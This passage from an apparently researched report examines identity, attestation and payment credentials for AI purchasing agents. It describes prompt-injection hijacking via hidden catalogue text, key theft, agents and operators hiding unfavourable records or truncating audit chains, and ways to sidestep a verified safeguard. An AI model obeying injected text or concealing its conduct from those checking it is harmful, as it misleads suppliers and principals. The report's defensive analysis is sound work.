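The simplest way to avoid a KYA check is not to disclose the agent. Some agents operate the user's own browser or phone apps, and Loosemore points out that the service may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. Bot-detection software can sometimes spot automation, but it can't show what the user allowed. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button.

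This already matters for shops, since most agent orders on Forter's network now come through ordinary web pages. A service can reject unsigned requests in a channel built for agents, as Vouched's *Security Model* recommends for protected pages, but a shop that did so on its ordinary pages would turn away its human customers. It can usually only record conduct under the customer's account, which mixes the person's orders with the agent's.

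If someone steals an agent's key, the checks all still pass. In Vouched's product, each signed request typically stays valid for five minutes and works only once, so an intercepted request is nearly useless. But a thief with the key can sign as many new requests as the agent's permission allows. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend keeping the key in a separate component, since a clever prompt may get an agent to reveal its secrets, but KYA-OS by default lets the agent's own process hold it. For agents that Vouched hosts, Vouched creates the key and stores an encrypted copy, which the KYA-OS specification doesn't allow. A break-in at Vouched could affect many customers at once.

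Cancelling the permission limits the damage only once suppliers know about it. None of the schemes that Zagidulin and Caballero surveyed can notify a supplier of a cancellation while the supplier is offline. A supplier that checks some common OAuth tokens locally will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, so a thief can use an hour-long token for up to an hour after the manufacturer has noticed the theft. The agent can also lose its history when its key is replaced. Vouched supports one kind of identifier that comes directly from the public key, so a new key means a new identifier. An identifier tied to the manufacturer's web domain would stay the same.

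A shell company can also pass the check. Suppose the manufacturer sets up a subsidiary with $100 in the bank and registers the agent in the subsidiary's name. The supplier can verify that the subsidiary exists and gave its permission, but would still have trouble collecting $18,000 from it. Banks deal with this by looking for the people who own or control a company. The workshop's agent profile would name the "ultimate legal person" behind the agent, but someone would have to verify that. A later section discusses whether state registers could help. In the meantime, the supplier could ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the parent company.

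The hardest case is one in which the principal is honest but the agent has been hijacked. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. If a parts catalogue contains hidden text that tells the agent to order 400 valves instead of 40, the agent may send a correctly signed order under a genuine permission. *AIP* (2026), another Internet-Draft on agent identity, puts the prevention of such attacks outside its scope. It lets someone revoke a hijacked agent quickly, which shortens the time it can do harm but doesn't undo the first order. A tight spending limit might have stopped the order for 400 valves, but it wouldn't stop an order for 40 of the wrong ones.

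### Limits on the action itself

Loosemore proposes that services also limit what any request can do, whoever or whatever sent it. Before a consequential action, the service would apply a spending cap or ask the person to confirm again. Afterwards it would issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. If the request failed a check, the service would refuse it and explain why.

The valve supplier could cap a first order on credit at $2,000, phone the purchasing manager about anything larger and wait a day before shipping. These measures work against a hijacked agent, a thief with the key and an undeclared agent in a browser, because none of them depends on knowing which of these placed the order. A similar check might have helped against the bearings fraud, if the first marketplace had asked for photographs before refunding $6,000.

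However, the confirmation has to reach the person. An agent that controls the manager's browser can probably click "yes" on a page in that browser, so a call or a message to another device would be safer. Too many confirmations would again lead people to approve requests unread. Some actions, such as handing over confidential drawings, are hard to reverse. Loosemore is also unsure how far lessons from payments will apply to benefits, health, housing and complaints.

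Receipts could also be used to build a track record. Under KYA-OS, the server checks the agent's request and signs its own response, so neither side can easily deny later what it sent. A pair of signed messages could prove that the manufacturer's agent reported cracked bearings and that the supplier refunded $6,000, but not that the bearings were cracked.

### Who pays, and whose record suffers

The supplier wants its money from the manufacturer even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. The law of agency, which decides when one party answers for another acting on its behalf, often supports this. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act it didn't authorise if a third party reasonably believed it had. Courts developed these rules for human agents, and South and colleagues are unsure how the rules will adapt to AI. They cite a Canadian case in which Air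 Canada unsuccessfully argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

Responsibility for an error can also depend on the supplier's conduct. South and colleagues describe the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a law adopted by 49 US states. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. A supplier that agreed to check spending limits but didn't could therefore be left with 360 unwanted valves.

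A track record is for the next counterparty, so who pays and what goes on the agent's record can come apart:

| What happened | Who probably owes the supplier | What the agent's record should show |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer told the agent to lie about the bearings | The manufacturer | That it followed a dishonest instruction; the fraud itself belongs on the manufacturer's record |
| Hidden text made the agent order 400 valves | The manufacturer, which may have a claim against its software vendor | The hijacking, and whether anyone has fixed the weakness |
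| The agent misread a drawing and ordered the wrong valves | The manufacturer | The mistake, under the model version that made it |
| A thief copied the key and placed orders from another computer | Depends on the contract and on how quickly the manufacturer reported the theft | The theft and the date of cancellation, but not the thief's orders |

Zagidulin and Caballero argue that an agent's own identifier can never be the responsible party. Agents may last for seconds, and punishment doesn't deter them. This is a good reason to bill the manufacturer and to record deliberate fraud under its name, so that it can't escape responsibility by deleting the agent. It's a weaker reason to record everything under the manufacturer's name, since a single company record would hide the difference between careful and careless agents. Marking each entry with the agent and model version would show that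 difference, provided someone has investigated well enough to know whether the 400 valves came from a hijacking, a mistake or a thief.

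## Signed attestations: what others can vouch for

Suppose an investigator concludes that hidden text in a catalogue caused the order for 400 valves. The manufacturer fixes the weakness and wants its next supplier to know, but its own word won't count for much. It could instead hire a testing company to attack the agent and sign a statement about the result. This attestation would go through four stages:

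1. The testing company, which is the issuer, examines the agent. For example, it gives the agent 300 catalogues that contain hidden orders and counts how often the agent obeys them.
2. The company writes down the result, the agent's identifier, the version it tested, an expiry date and the address of its list of cancelled statements. It then signs all of this with its private key.
3. The agent presents the statement to the supplier. As in Drake's registry, it also signs a fresh challenge with its own key.
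4. The supplier's software checks the signature and the expiry date, confirms that the statement refers to this agent, and looks for it on the list of cancelled statements. It also has to decide whether to accept this issuer at all.

*AgentDID* (2026) includes a sample attestation that an issuer might sign. In it, an evaluator gives an agent a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests of planning and tool use, and links to the full report.

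Many claims about agents are self-declared. Otsuka and colleagues note that this is true of agent cards, which are files that advertise an agent's skills to other agents. The operator can sign the card, but the signature only proves who made the claims. In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) make a similar criticism of capability claims in general, and propose testing them and recording the proof on a blockchain.

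### Showing one fact without the rest

A marketplace's statement about the manufacturer's agent might include its number of orders, its lost disputes, its average order value and its main suppliers. With selective disclosure, the manufacturer can show a new supplier the disputes but not the rest.

In one common method, the marketplace attaches a random number to each fact and computes a hash of each pair. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The marketplace then signs the list of hashes. The agent gives the supplier the signed list, the number of disputes and the matching random number. The supplier recomputes the hash of those two and finds it on the list. Without the random numbers, the supplier could work out hidden facts such as order values by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

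A zero-knowledge proof can reveal even less. It could show the supplier that the agent has lost fewer than five disputes without revealing how many. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that each check still leaves a record of when it happened and who asked, and that enough of these records would reveal a company's whole fleet of agents.

Selective disclosure also lets an agent hide its disputes, unless the supplier rejects statements that leave them out.

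### What each kind of attestation proves

| Attestation | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Whom the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation or certificate | The issuer vouches for a result | Conduct in other settings or after a change | The issuer |
| Record of software components | Who vouches for the model, code and tools, and where they came from | That they are safe, or that the live agent uses them | Whoever built and signed them |
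| Protected-hardware report | A particular program started on genuine protected hardware | That the program is any good | The chip maker or cloud provider, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Computation proof | A stated program produced a stated output | That the input was true, or that the live agent uses this program | The proof method and the software that checks it |
| Receipt for one action | The signer recorded this action | Whether the goods were sound, and what other actions took place | The signer |
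| Statement about misconduct | The issuer makes this accusation | Whether the accusation is true | The issuer and any investigator |

### Safety certificates

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that certificates could cover the tools an agent can use, its capabilities, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive information. It advises issuers to certify only what current science can establish. It may be difficult, for instance, to put a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certificate stating that an agent "ignored 297 of 300 hidden orders in October" is therefore better than one calling it "safe".

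*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a September draft for banks and other financial firms, applies this principle in detail. It proposes a document that covers one deployed agent. In it, the firm claims that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy and in a specified setting, for specific kinds of action and under listed controls. At the lowest level of assurance, the firm only describes its agent. At the next level, the firm runs its own tests, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. If the four parts of the claim have different assurance levels, the headline level is the lowest of them. Failing any safety minimum blocks the document, regardless of the average score.

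Hsu and colleagues also warn against relying on a certificate for something it doesn't cover. Outside auditors use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to certify that an organisation manages its AI in a structured way. The pump manufacturer could hold this certificate and still run a purchasing agent that nobody has tested.

### Components, protected hardware and computation proofs

Software companies already sign records of where their code came from. Otsuka and colleagues describe how two such systems, SLSA and Sigstore, can also cover the training, fine-tuning and deployment of AI models. If someone discovers a flaw in a model, a supplier could see which agents were built on it. But the records describe what should be running, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model.

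Protected hardware can supply some of the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that isolates a program even from the machine's own operating system, and it can produce a signed report of which program it started. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's answers had gone through a particular safeguard:

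1. The developer loads a public safeguard program into a TEE on Amazon's cloud, which computes a hash of the program. The developer's private agent is loaded afterwards and isn't part of the hash.
2. A user sends a request. The program runs the agent, applies the safeguard, and hashes the request and the response together.
3. Amazon's system signs a report that contains both hashes.
4. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the first hash with one computed from the public code, and compares the second with the request and response.

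The researchers then tried to cheat the checks by changing a line of the safeguard in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change. Running in the TEE made the safeguards and responses 25% to 38% slower. The server cost only $0.19 an hour, though that was about 18 times as much as a basic one.

The proof shows that the safeguard was used, but not how well it works. Llama Guard 3, one of the safeguards in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public code to find ways around the safeguard. Users have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly. They also have to trust the outside company that runs the AI model, because the agent reached its model over the internet.

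Private code causes another difficulty, because its hash means nothing to a supplier who has never seen the program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a workaround in which an auditor reads the code and signs a statement about its hash, so the supplier only has to compare hashes. This still relies on the auditor's judgement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that the source code the auditor reads must be reproducibly built, so that others who compile it get exactly the program the hardware measured.

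Even then, the hardware report describes the program only as it was at launch. Otsuka and colleagues observe that if a catalogue hijacks the agent an hour later, the TEE will keep running the hijacked agent.

Computation proofs don't require trusting a chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the manufacturer could show that a stated program had turned a private parts list into an order for 40 valves, and the supplier could check this without seeing the list. However, Jin and colleagues say such proofs take too much computation to be practical for AI models. A proof also doesn't show that the agent now placing orders runs the program in the proof, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Even a valid proof doesn't show that the parts list was correct.

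### Receipts for single actions

A track record needs evidence of what the agent did, and most of that evidence currently comes from the agent's side. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that this lets misbehaving software write its own log. In the paper's design, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request signs a receipt for it.

If the first marketplace used Sello, it would process the refund request and then write a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then sign it and add it to a public log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge one without the marketplace's key. Someone who steals that key can write any date on a receipt but can't change the log's record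 of when it was added. Sello therefore rejects receipts logged after the key is cancelled and keeps the earlier ones, though these could include forgeries from before anyone noticed the theft.

Sello is designed to let owners monitor their agents, which limits its use as a track record. Only the manufacturer can read the receipts, so the valve supplier would depend on the manufacturer to reveal them. The log groups receipts by the access token the agent used, and the manufacturer could use a separate token for anything it might want to hide. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

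Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, links the records together so that a missing one leaves a gap. The design is an individual Internet-Draft for AGTP, a proposed communication protocol for agents, and it expired on November 22, 2026. Suppose the valve supplier also uses an agent, which answers an order from the manufacturer's agent:

1. The supplier's agent writes a record that identifies the responsible owner, the request, the response and the action. If a control system approved the action, the record also identifies that system's evaluation and its verdict.
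2. It adds the Audit-ID of its own previous record. Its very first record has 64 zeros here.
3. It signs the record and hashes the result. This hash is the new Audit-ID, which will go into the next record.

An investigator starts from the latest Audit-ID and works backwards to the first record, checking each hash and signature. They also check the approvals, the order of the timestamps and whether the agent was in good standing at the time. If someone deletes or alters record 300, the link between it and record 301 breaks. Hood treats any such break as evidence of forgery or omission.

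The end of the chain is less secure. If record 501 concerns an order that the supplier's agent took payment for and never filled, the agent can present record 500 as its latest, and the chain up to that point will still verify. An agent that still has its signing key could also rewrite its recent records and sign them again. Hood requires the agent's store to be append-only, but the agent keeps that store itself. A customer with a copy of record 501 could expose the deception, if the next customer knew whom to ask. The agent that answers a request writes the record, so the history of an agent that mostly buys would be scattered across its suppliers' chains.

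### False, outdated and missing statements

A signed statement can still be false, because the signature only protects its wording. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to, and a 2009 study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't. This makes sense if certification is easy to get, because sites with something to hide gain the most from it. A lenient certificate for agents could also attract customers with something to hide.

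A statement that was true when the issuer signed it can also be misleading a month later. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the assessor examined. Hsu and colleagues would give each profile an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it or require new tests, such as a new model, a new kind of action or the removal of an important control.

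Someone still has to check whether the agent has changed. The design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions just before the agent runs, and refuses to start it if any differ. But it doesn't repeat the check for other agents that later receive the request. Its simulation also doesn't produce a signed report that an outside supplier could rely on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could provide one, but if the agent uses a model on another company's servers, that company can update the model without changing the hash in the report.

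The third problem is that the agent decides what to present. Suppose a flawed agent has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test, and its operator commissions ten independent tests. The agent has an 89% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The operator can then present a genuine certificate from an honest issuer and discard the failures.

A supplier could treat a missing certificate as a bad sign, which would give agents a reason to show good results. But as Ramil and colleagues note, a missing attribute can mean that the agent is withholding it or that it doesn't apply. A new agent, for example, may have no dispute history.

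*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes "negative credentials", signed statements of misbehaviour that do lasting damage to an agent's reputation. The first marketplace could sign one about the bearings. But if the valve supplier relies on the manufacturer's agent to pass it on, the supplier will never see it.

Negative records therefore need a registry that the supplier can check directly. The marketplace would file its statement under the agent's identifier, and the supplier would look up that identifier before shipping on credit. Lenders similarly ask a credit bureau about a borrower instead of relying on references the borrower chose. Lists of cancelled certificates already work this way. The issuer publishes them, and the agent can't remove an entry.

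The agent could still deliver the registry's answer. Each morning, the registry could sign a statement that it had no unresolved complaints against the agent, and the supplier could refuse credit to any agent without one. A missing statement would then suggest an unresolved complaint. However, the statement would cover only complaints that someone had filed under the right identifier. ERC-8004, which a later section covers, includes a public registry for the results of validation checks.

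### Who vouches for the issuers

In the fourth stage of the attestation, the supplier had to decide whether to accept the testing company. It could check a list of accredited issuers, for which *How to Count AIs* points to browsers' lists of certificate authorities as a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and specialist qualifications. Hsu and colleagues leave open what should qualify an independent assessor.

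Governments have begun to make such lists. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that the state's governor signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that assess AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it doesn't require anyone to get an assessment. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Neither law seems likely to cover a marketplace that signs a statement about a disputed refund.

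Accreditation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a company pays for its own assessment. Kalkar and colleagues want to put a fund between whoever pays and whoever evaluates.

Another option is to make issuers pay for false statements. If an issuer saves $4,000 by skipping the tests and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $80,000 to make skipping them unprofitable. But an honest issuer can also miss a flaw, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors could face liability out of proportion to their fees and suggests that regulators may sometimes need to protect them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would make licensed assessors of the most advanced models immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would largely shield careless assessors as well as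 honest ones.

Suppliers could also choose among competing issuers. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index of agents in which a counterparty, such as a supplier, can accept only the issuers on its own list, require at least two independent audits, or check each issuer's reputation score. Careless issuers lose out to competitors if suppliers notice their mistakes. But the agent's operator usually picks the issuer, and may prefer a lenient one.

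Requiring two audits also helps less than it seems to, because the flawed agent that takes ten tests still has a 62% chance of passing at least two. A better safeguard would be to make issuers publicly register each test before it starts, so that a supplier could see the other eight. Kalkar and colleagues already want assessors to record a plan before testing, and publicly registering the test would be a small addition.

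## Payment-network credentials: how Visa, Mastercard and Ant recognise agents

A new testing company or registry has to persuade merchants to accept its signature. Visa and Mastercard have an advantage because merchants already rely on their approvals when shipping goods. When a customer pays by card, the network passes the merchant's request to the bank that issued the card and returns an approval or a refusal. Since 2025, both networks and the payment company Ant International have begun to vouch for agents.

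Merchants have trouble telling a customer's agent from a malicious bot. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. This is normal for an agent, but a fraud filter may distrust it. A shop loses sales if it blocks such purchases, but if it allows them, it lets in bots that test stolen card numbers.

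### One purchase through Visa's protocol

Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol on October 14, 2025. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing manager asks a shopping agent to buy 40 valves from an online shop with the company's Visa card. The purchase would work like this:

1. Before any of this, the agent's developer applies to a Visa programme called Intelligent Commerce. Visa vets the agent and approves it.
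2. The developer keeps a private key, and Visa lists the matching public key in a directory.
3. The agent opens the shop's page for valves. It attaches a signature to the web request, with a label that means it is browsing.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the shop's traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature.
5. The agent goes to the checkout and signs a new request, this time with a label that means it is paying. It can also pass on details about the customer and the payment.

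Visa has disclosed little about the approval in step 1. In an interview with VentureBeat at the launch, a Visa executive didn't give the criteria or say whether Visa charges a fee. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually takes.

The signature in step 3 follows Web Bot Auth, a proposal for bots to identify themselves cryptographically. Websites have mostly had to judge a bot by its network address and the name its software gives, and Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a bot can fake both. The signature travels in the request's headers, so agents that choose to sign can also do so on ordinary web pages, where most agent orders on Forter's network now take place.

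### How a copied or altered request fails

What the agent signs is a short text called the signature base. The agent builds it from the request, and the shop rebuilds it independently by the same rules. For the valve purchase, it might look like this:

```
"@authority": valves.example
"@path": /checkout
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@path");created=1796083200;
  expires=1796086800;keyid="k4Zr...";alg="ed25519";
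  nonce="t7Qx...";tag="agent-payer-auth"
```

The first two lines contain the shop's address and the page. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the signature valid for an hour, as in Cloudflare's sample request. The keyid identifies the public key, and the tag indicates that the agent is paying. The nonce is a random string that the agent uses only once.

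According to Lohe and Allen, Cloudflare confirms that the request has a signature, finds the key, checks the time and tag, and makes sure nobody has used the nonce recently. It then rebuilds the signature base and tests the signature against it.

Suppose a thief copies the signed request and sends it to the shop again. The shop rejects the copy because it has already seen the nonce. The signature base includes the nonce, the expiry time and whether the request is for browsing or paying, so changing any of these would invalidate the old signature. A different shop would also reject the copy, because it puts its own address in the first line of the signature base. Resending the copy later also fails, as long as the shop remembers each nonce until the signature expires.

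The signature protects only what is in the signature base. In Cloudflare's sample, that excludes anything after a question mark in the web address and the body of the request, where a shop might put the quantity. Changing the quantity there from 40 valves to 400 would not invalidate the signature. Encryption normally prevents outsiders from making such a change in transit. The customer and payment details have further protection because the agent signs each set separately with the same key, according to Legal Context Protocol, a separate project that hopes to attach legal terms to agent transactions.

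None of this protects the shop from a hijacked agent, which would sign its order for 400 valves correctly.

### What the shop learns about the agent

The protocol gives the shop three kinds of information:

- **Agent intent:** an approved agent wants to look at a particular product or buy it.
- **Consumer recognition:** the customer does or doesn't have an account with the shop, or has dealt with it before.
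- **Payment information:** the agent can include payment data that suits the shop's checkout.

If the customer consents, the agent can also pass on their email address, phone number or loyalty number, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the public description that accompanies its sample code. This helps a shop recognise a regular customer who has sent an agent. But the protocol has no field for how the agent has behaved at other shops.

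It's also unclear whose behaviour such a field would describe. Lohe and Allen write that the networks wanted to authenticate each agent developer, which suggests that everyone who uses a popular shopping agent may share one key. A record under that key would combine honest customers' purchases with a fraudster's, as would a record attached to a model.

The protocol still provides a keyid that is the same at every shop, which ordinary web pages did not. Each shop can use it to keep its own records on the agent. Two shops could in principle compare their records, but the protocol gives them no way to do so.

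Visa can presumably remove an agent by deleting its key from the directory. The removal may not take effect at every shop immediately, because Cloudflare caches keys instead of fetching them for each request.

### Mastercard's tokens

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay on April 29, 2025, about six months before Visa's protocol. Agents must register and pass verification before they can pay. Developers register them through Agent Sign-Up, according to Banking Exchange's *Citi & U.S. Bank to Pilot Mastercard’s AI Payments Service*. Shops then recognise the agent in much the same way as a Visa-approved one. Mastercard has its own directory of public keys, and Cloudflare runs the same checks on the signature.

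The payment itself uses what Mastercard calls an Agentic Token. A token is a number that stands in for the card number, and phones already use tokens for contactless payments. The shop charges the token, and Mastercard matches it to the card account. Mastercard restricts each Agentic Token to one agent acting for one cardholder, so a thief couldn't use a copied token in another agent. The cardholder can also stop using the agent without replacing the card.

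According to Legal Context Protocol, the agent can enter the token and a changing security code in the usual card fields, so a shop needn't rebuild its checkout. Mastercard also intends to let everyone involved in the payment, from the shop to the cardholder's bank, see that an agent made it.

In June 2026, Mastercard extended the programme to payments between machines. Every agent in the extended version has a credential, and an organisation can set spending limits that software enforces. The pump manufacturer, for example, could cap what its agent pays for computing time.

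### Proving what the cardholder asked for

A token shows that the agent may use the card, but not what the cardholder wanted it to buy. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to record this. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it on March 5 as a record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. The open specification is still a draft, at version 0.1.

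Suppose the purchasing manager wants the agent to buy valves for up to $3,000 from either of two named shops, and doesn't want to approve the final order. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out three layers of signed statements for this case:

1. The manager's bank signs a credential with the manager's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the manager's device. It lasts about a year.
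2. The manager sets the limits and signs them with that device. The signed limits include the agent's own public key, so no other agent can use them. They last between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent chooses the valves and signs two statements that last about five minutes. One goes to the payment network and contains the payment details. The other goes to the shop and contains the order.

Anyone who receives a statement can trace it back through the keys, because the manager's statement contains the agent's key and the bank's statement contains the manager's key. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, adds that the manager must pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy anything.

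The two statements in the third layer also contain the same fingerprint of the checkout. Without it, an agent could show the shop a $900 order and send the network the payment details for a different order.

If the manager is present to approve the final order, two layers are enough. The manager signs the exact items and price, the signature is valid for about 15 minutes, and the agent only passes it on. This suits a repeat order but loses much of the convenience of having an agent.

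Software can check some of the limits in the second layer: the amount, the shop and who gets the money. A product's name, brand, colour and size are included only as information. If the manager asks for brass valves and the agent buys $2,800 of steel ones from an approved shop, the payment can pass every automatic check. Many of the mistakes that agents made in Visa's shopping experiment could pass too.

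The record would at least help show who made the mistake. The shop could prove that it received an order for steel valves, and the manager could prove that the instructions said brass. Fourez expects this to make resolving disputes quick and fair. However, the specification does not cover dispute resolution, so someone else has to use the evidence to decide. A later section covers that decision, including chargebacks (payments that a cardholder's bank reverses) and Intent Services, a project at EMVCo, the card networks' standards body.

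A valid permission is also little evidence that the agent is any good. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, argues this and reports that the specification reserves a place for statements about the agent, which could describe its behaviour. Pico's post advertises a product that would fill this gap, so Pico has a reason to make the gap look important, but the steel valves example is enough to show that it exists.

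Pico also suggests using these records to build a track record, since each one connects an agent, its limits and an outcome. The privacy design makes this harder because the network normally receives only the payment details and the shop only the order details. Mastercard could therefore learn that an agent spent $2,800 at an approved shop without learning that it bought the wrong valves.

### Ant's wallets and its private rating

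Cards matter less in much of Asia, where many people pay through an app. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects more than 40 digital wallets with a combined 1.8 billion user accounts. In April 2026, the company launched the Agentic Mobile Protocol, which lets an agent pay from a wallet on a phone, a watch or a car's built-in screen. The user can see what the agent is doing and can change or cancel its task at any time. Agents can also use the protocol to pay each other amounts as small as a millionth of a dollar.

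Ant has published the protocol as open source and is working with the Alipay+ wallets to adopt it, so the 1.8 billion accounts are only its potential reach.

The protocol uses a know-your-agent framework to establish an agent's identity and certify what it is authorised to do. It uses a separate Agent Trust Rating to determine whether the agent is trustworthy and how much it may do on its own. Ant describes the rating as dynamic, so it presumably changes with new information. The rating is proprietary, although the protocol is open.

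Ant's agent rating could be the closest thing to a conduct record in any of the three companies' schemes. For example, an agent with a good rating might be able to spend $200 without asking its user, and Ant might cut that limit to $20 after several disputed orders. But the launch announcement doesn't explain what goes into the rating, which might depend mainly on past behaviour, or on the developer's identity and a few security tests. It also doesn't explain whether a merchant can see the rating or how an operator could challenge it.

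Ant could reasonably keep some of this secret. If 50 small honest purchases raised an agent's limit to $200, a fraudster who knew this could cheaply make them. But secrecy prevents an honest operator from finding out that Ant has attributed another agent's disputes to it. Ant could publish the kinds of evidence it uses and let each operator see its own record, while keeping the exact formula private.

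### The 2026 pilots

On October 20, 2026, Visa announced a pilot in which agents pay business invoices. BILL, which helps companies pay their bills, provides the agent, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payment, receives the money. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that the agent has a tokenised card and clear instructions on what to pay, and that nobody has to authenticate the payment when it happens. Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent.

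Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) notes that the buyer still controls which invoices to approve. The agent therefore doesn't choose the supplier or negotiate the price. The pilot also doesn't help the valve supplier, which sells on 30 days' credit and has already shipped by the time an agent pays the approved invoice.

In the other pilot, the agent had slightly more to decide. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of JPMorgan's payments business, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company. According to Daly, Hyundai Card's agent managed the balance of a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency exchanges to keep it topped up. A second agent, at Kinexys, verified the first agent's identity and checked each request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's agent could then carry out the exchange, pass the request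 to a human or refuse it.

Kinexys and Hyundai Card tested agents on simulated transactions between hypothetical foreign subsidiaries, according to the Korean journalist 홍 (2026) in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*. Kinexys built the agents and the security checks, while Hyundai Card planned the scenario and the controls on what the agents could do. Each agent dealt with only one other agent, and both companies knew in advance which one. This was a reasonable test of the agents' authority, but it couldn't show how an agent would deal with an unfamiliar agent.

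Other announcements describe single purchases. Visa and Lianlian (2026) reported in July that an agent had found a product sample for a small business and bought it from a supplier, with the support of Visa's directory of agents. In April, Mastercard (2026) announced that an agent had booked a ride from Bangkok's Suvarnabhumi airport in a controlled pilot. These purchases show that the connections work, but measuring how often approved agents make mistakes would require thousands of purchases and a count of the failures.

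### Few published volumes

The networks mostly report how many partners they have, which doesn't show how many purchases agents make. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in late October 2026 and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026), which drew on the same week's earnings call, reported that business payments by agents looked promising but that AI-driven commerce was still small.

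Pico writes that Ramp, which manages business spending, processes agent payments through Visa's protocol for more than 50,000 companies. This may be the number of companies that could use the service, and it doesn't show how many agents have made payments.

A track record based on few purchases can miss rare problems. An agent that causes a dispute in 1% of its purchases has about a 37% chance of completing 100 purchases without a dispute.

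### The three schemes compared

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | An approved agent, and optionally its customer | A registered agent, the cardholder and the cardholder's limits | An agent and what it is authorised to do |
| Who admits and removes agents | Visa | Mastercard; the cardholder chooses which agents may use the card | Ant decides how far to trust an agent; the user can cancel its tasks |
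| What history the company could build up | Payments, refunds and disputes | The same, and the payment half of each signed record | Wallet payments and whatever feeds the Agent Trust Rating |
| What a merchant sees | A valid signature, whether the agent is browsing or paying, and details of the customer and payment | A valid signature, a token and a signed order with proof of permission | A payment; Ant hasn't announced whether the merchant sees the rating |

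The third row describes what each company is in a position to record. Visa and Mastercard haven't announced a conduct file for each agent.

None of the three launch announcements explains what would get an agent removed or how its developer could appeal. VentureBeat warns that Visa's control over approval could favour large technology companies over startups, and that Visa might face pressure to block agents from competitors or politically controversial groups. An unapproved agent could still visit online shops, but those that block most automated traffic might turn it away.

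A cardholder's bank can also block an agent that the network has approved. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given them their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A good record would not help such an agent much, because the bank objects to how the agent got the card details.

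### What the network can see and the merchant can't

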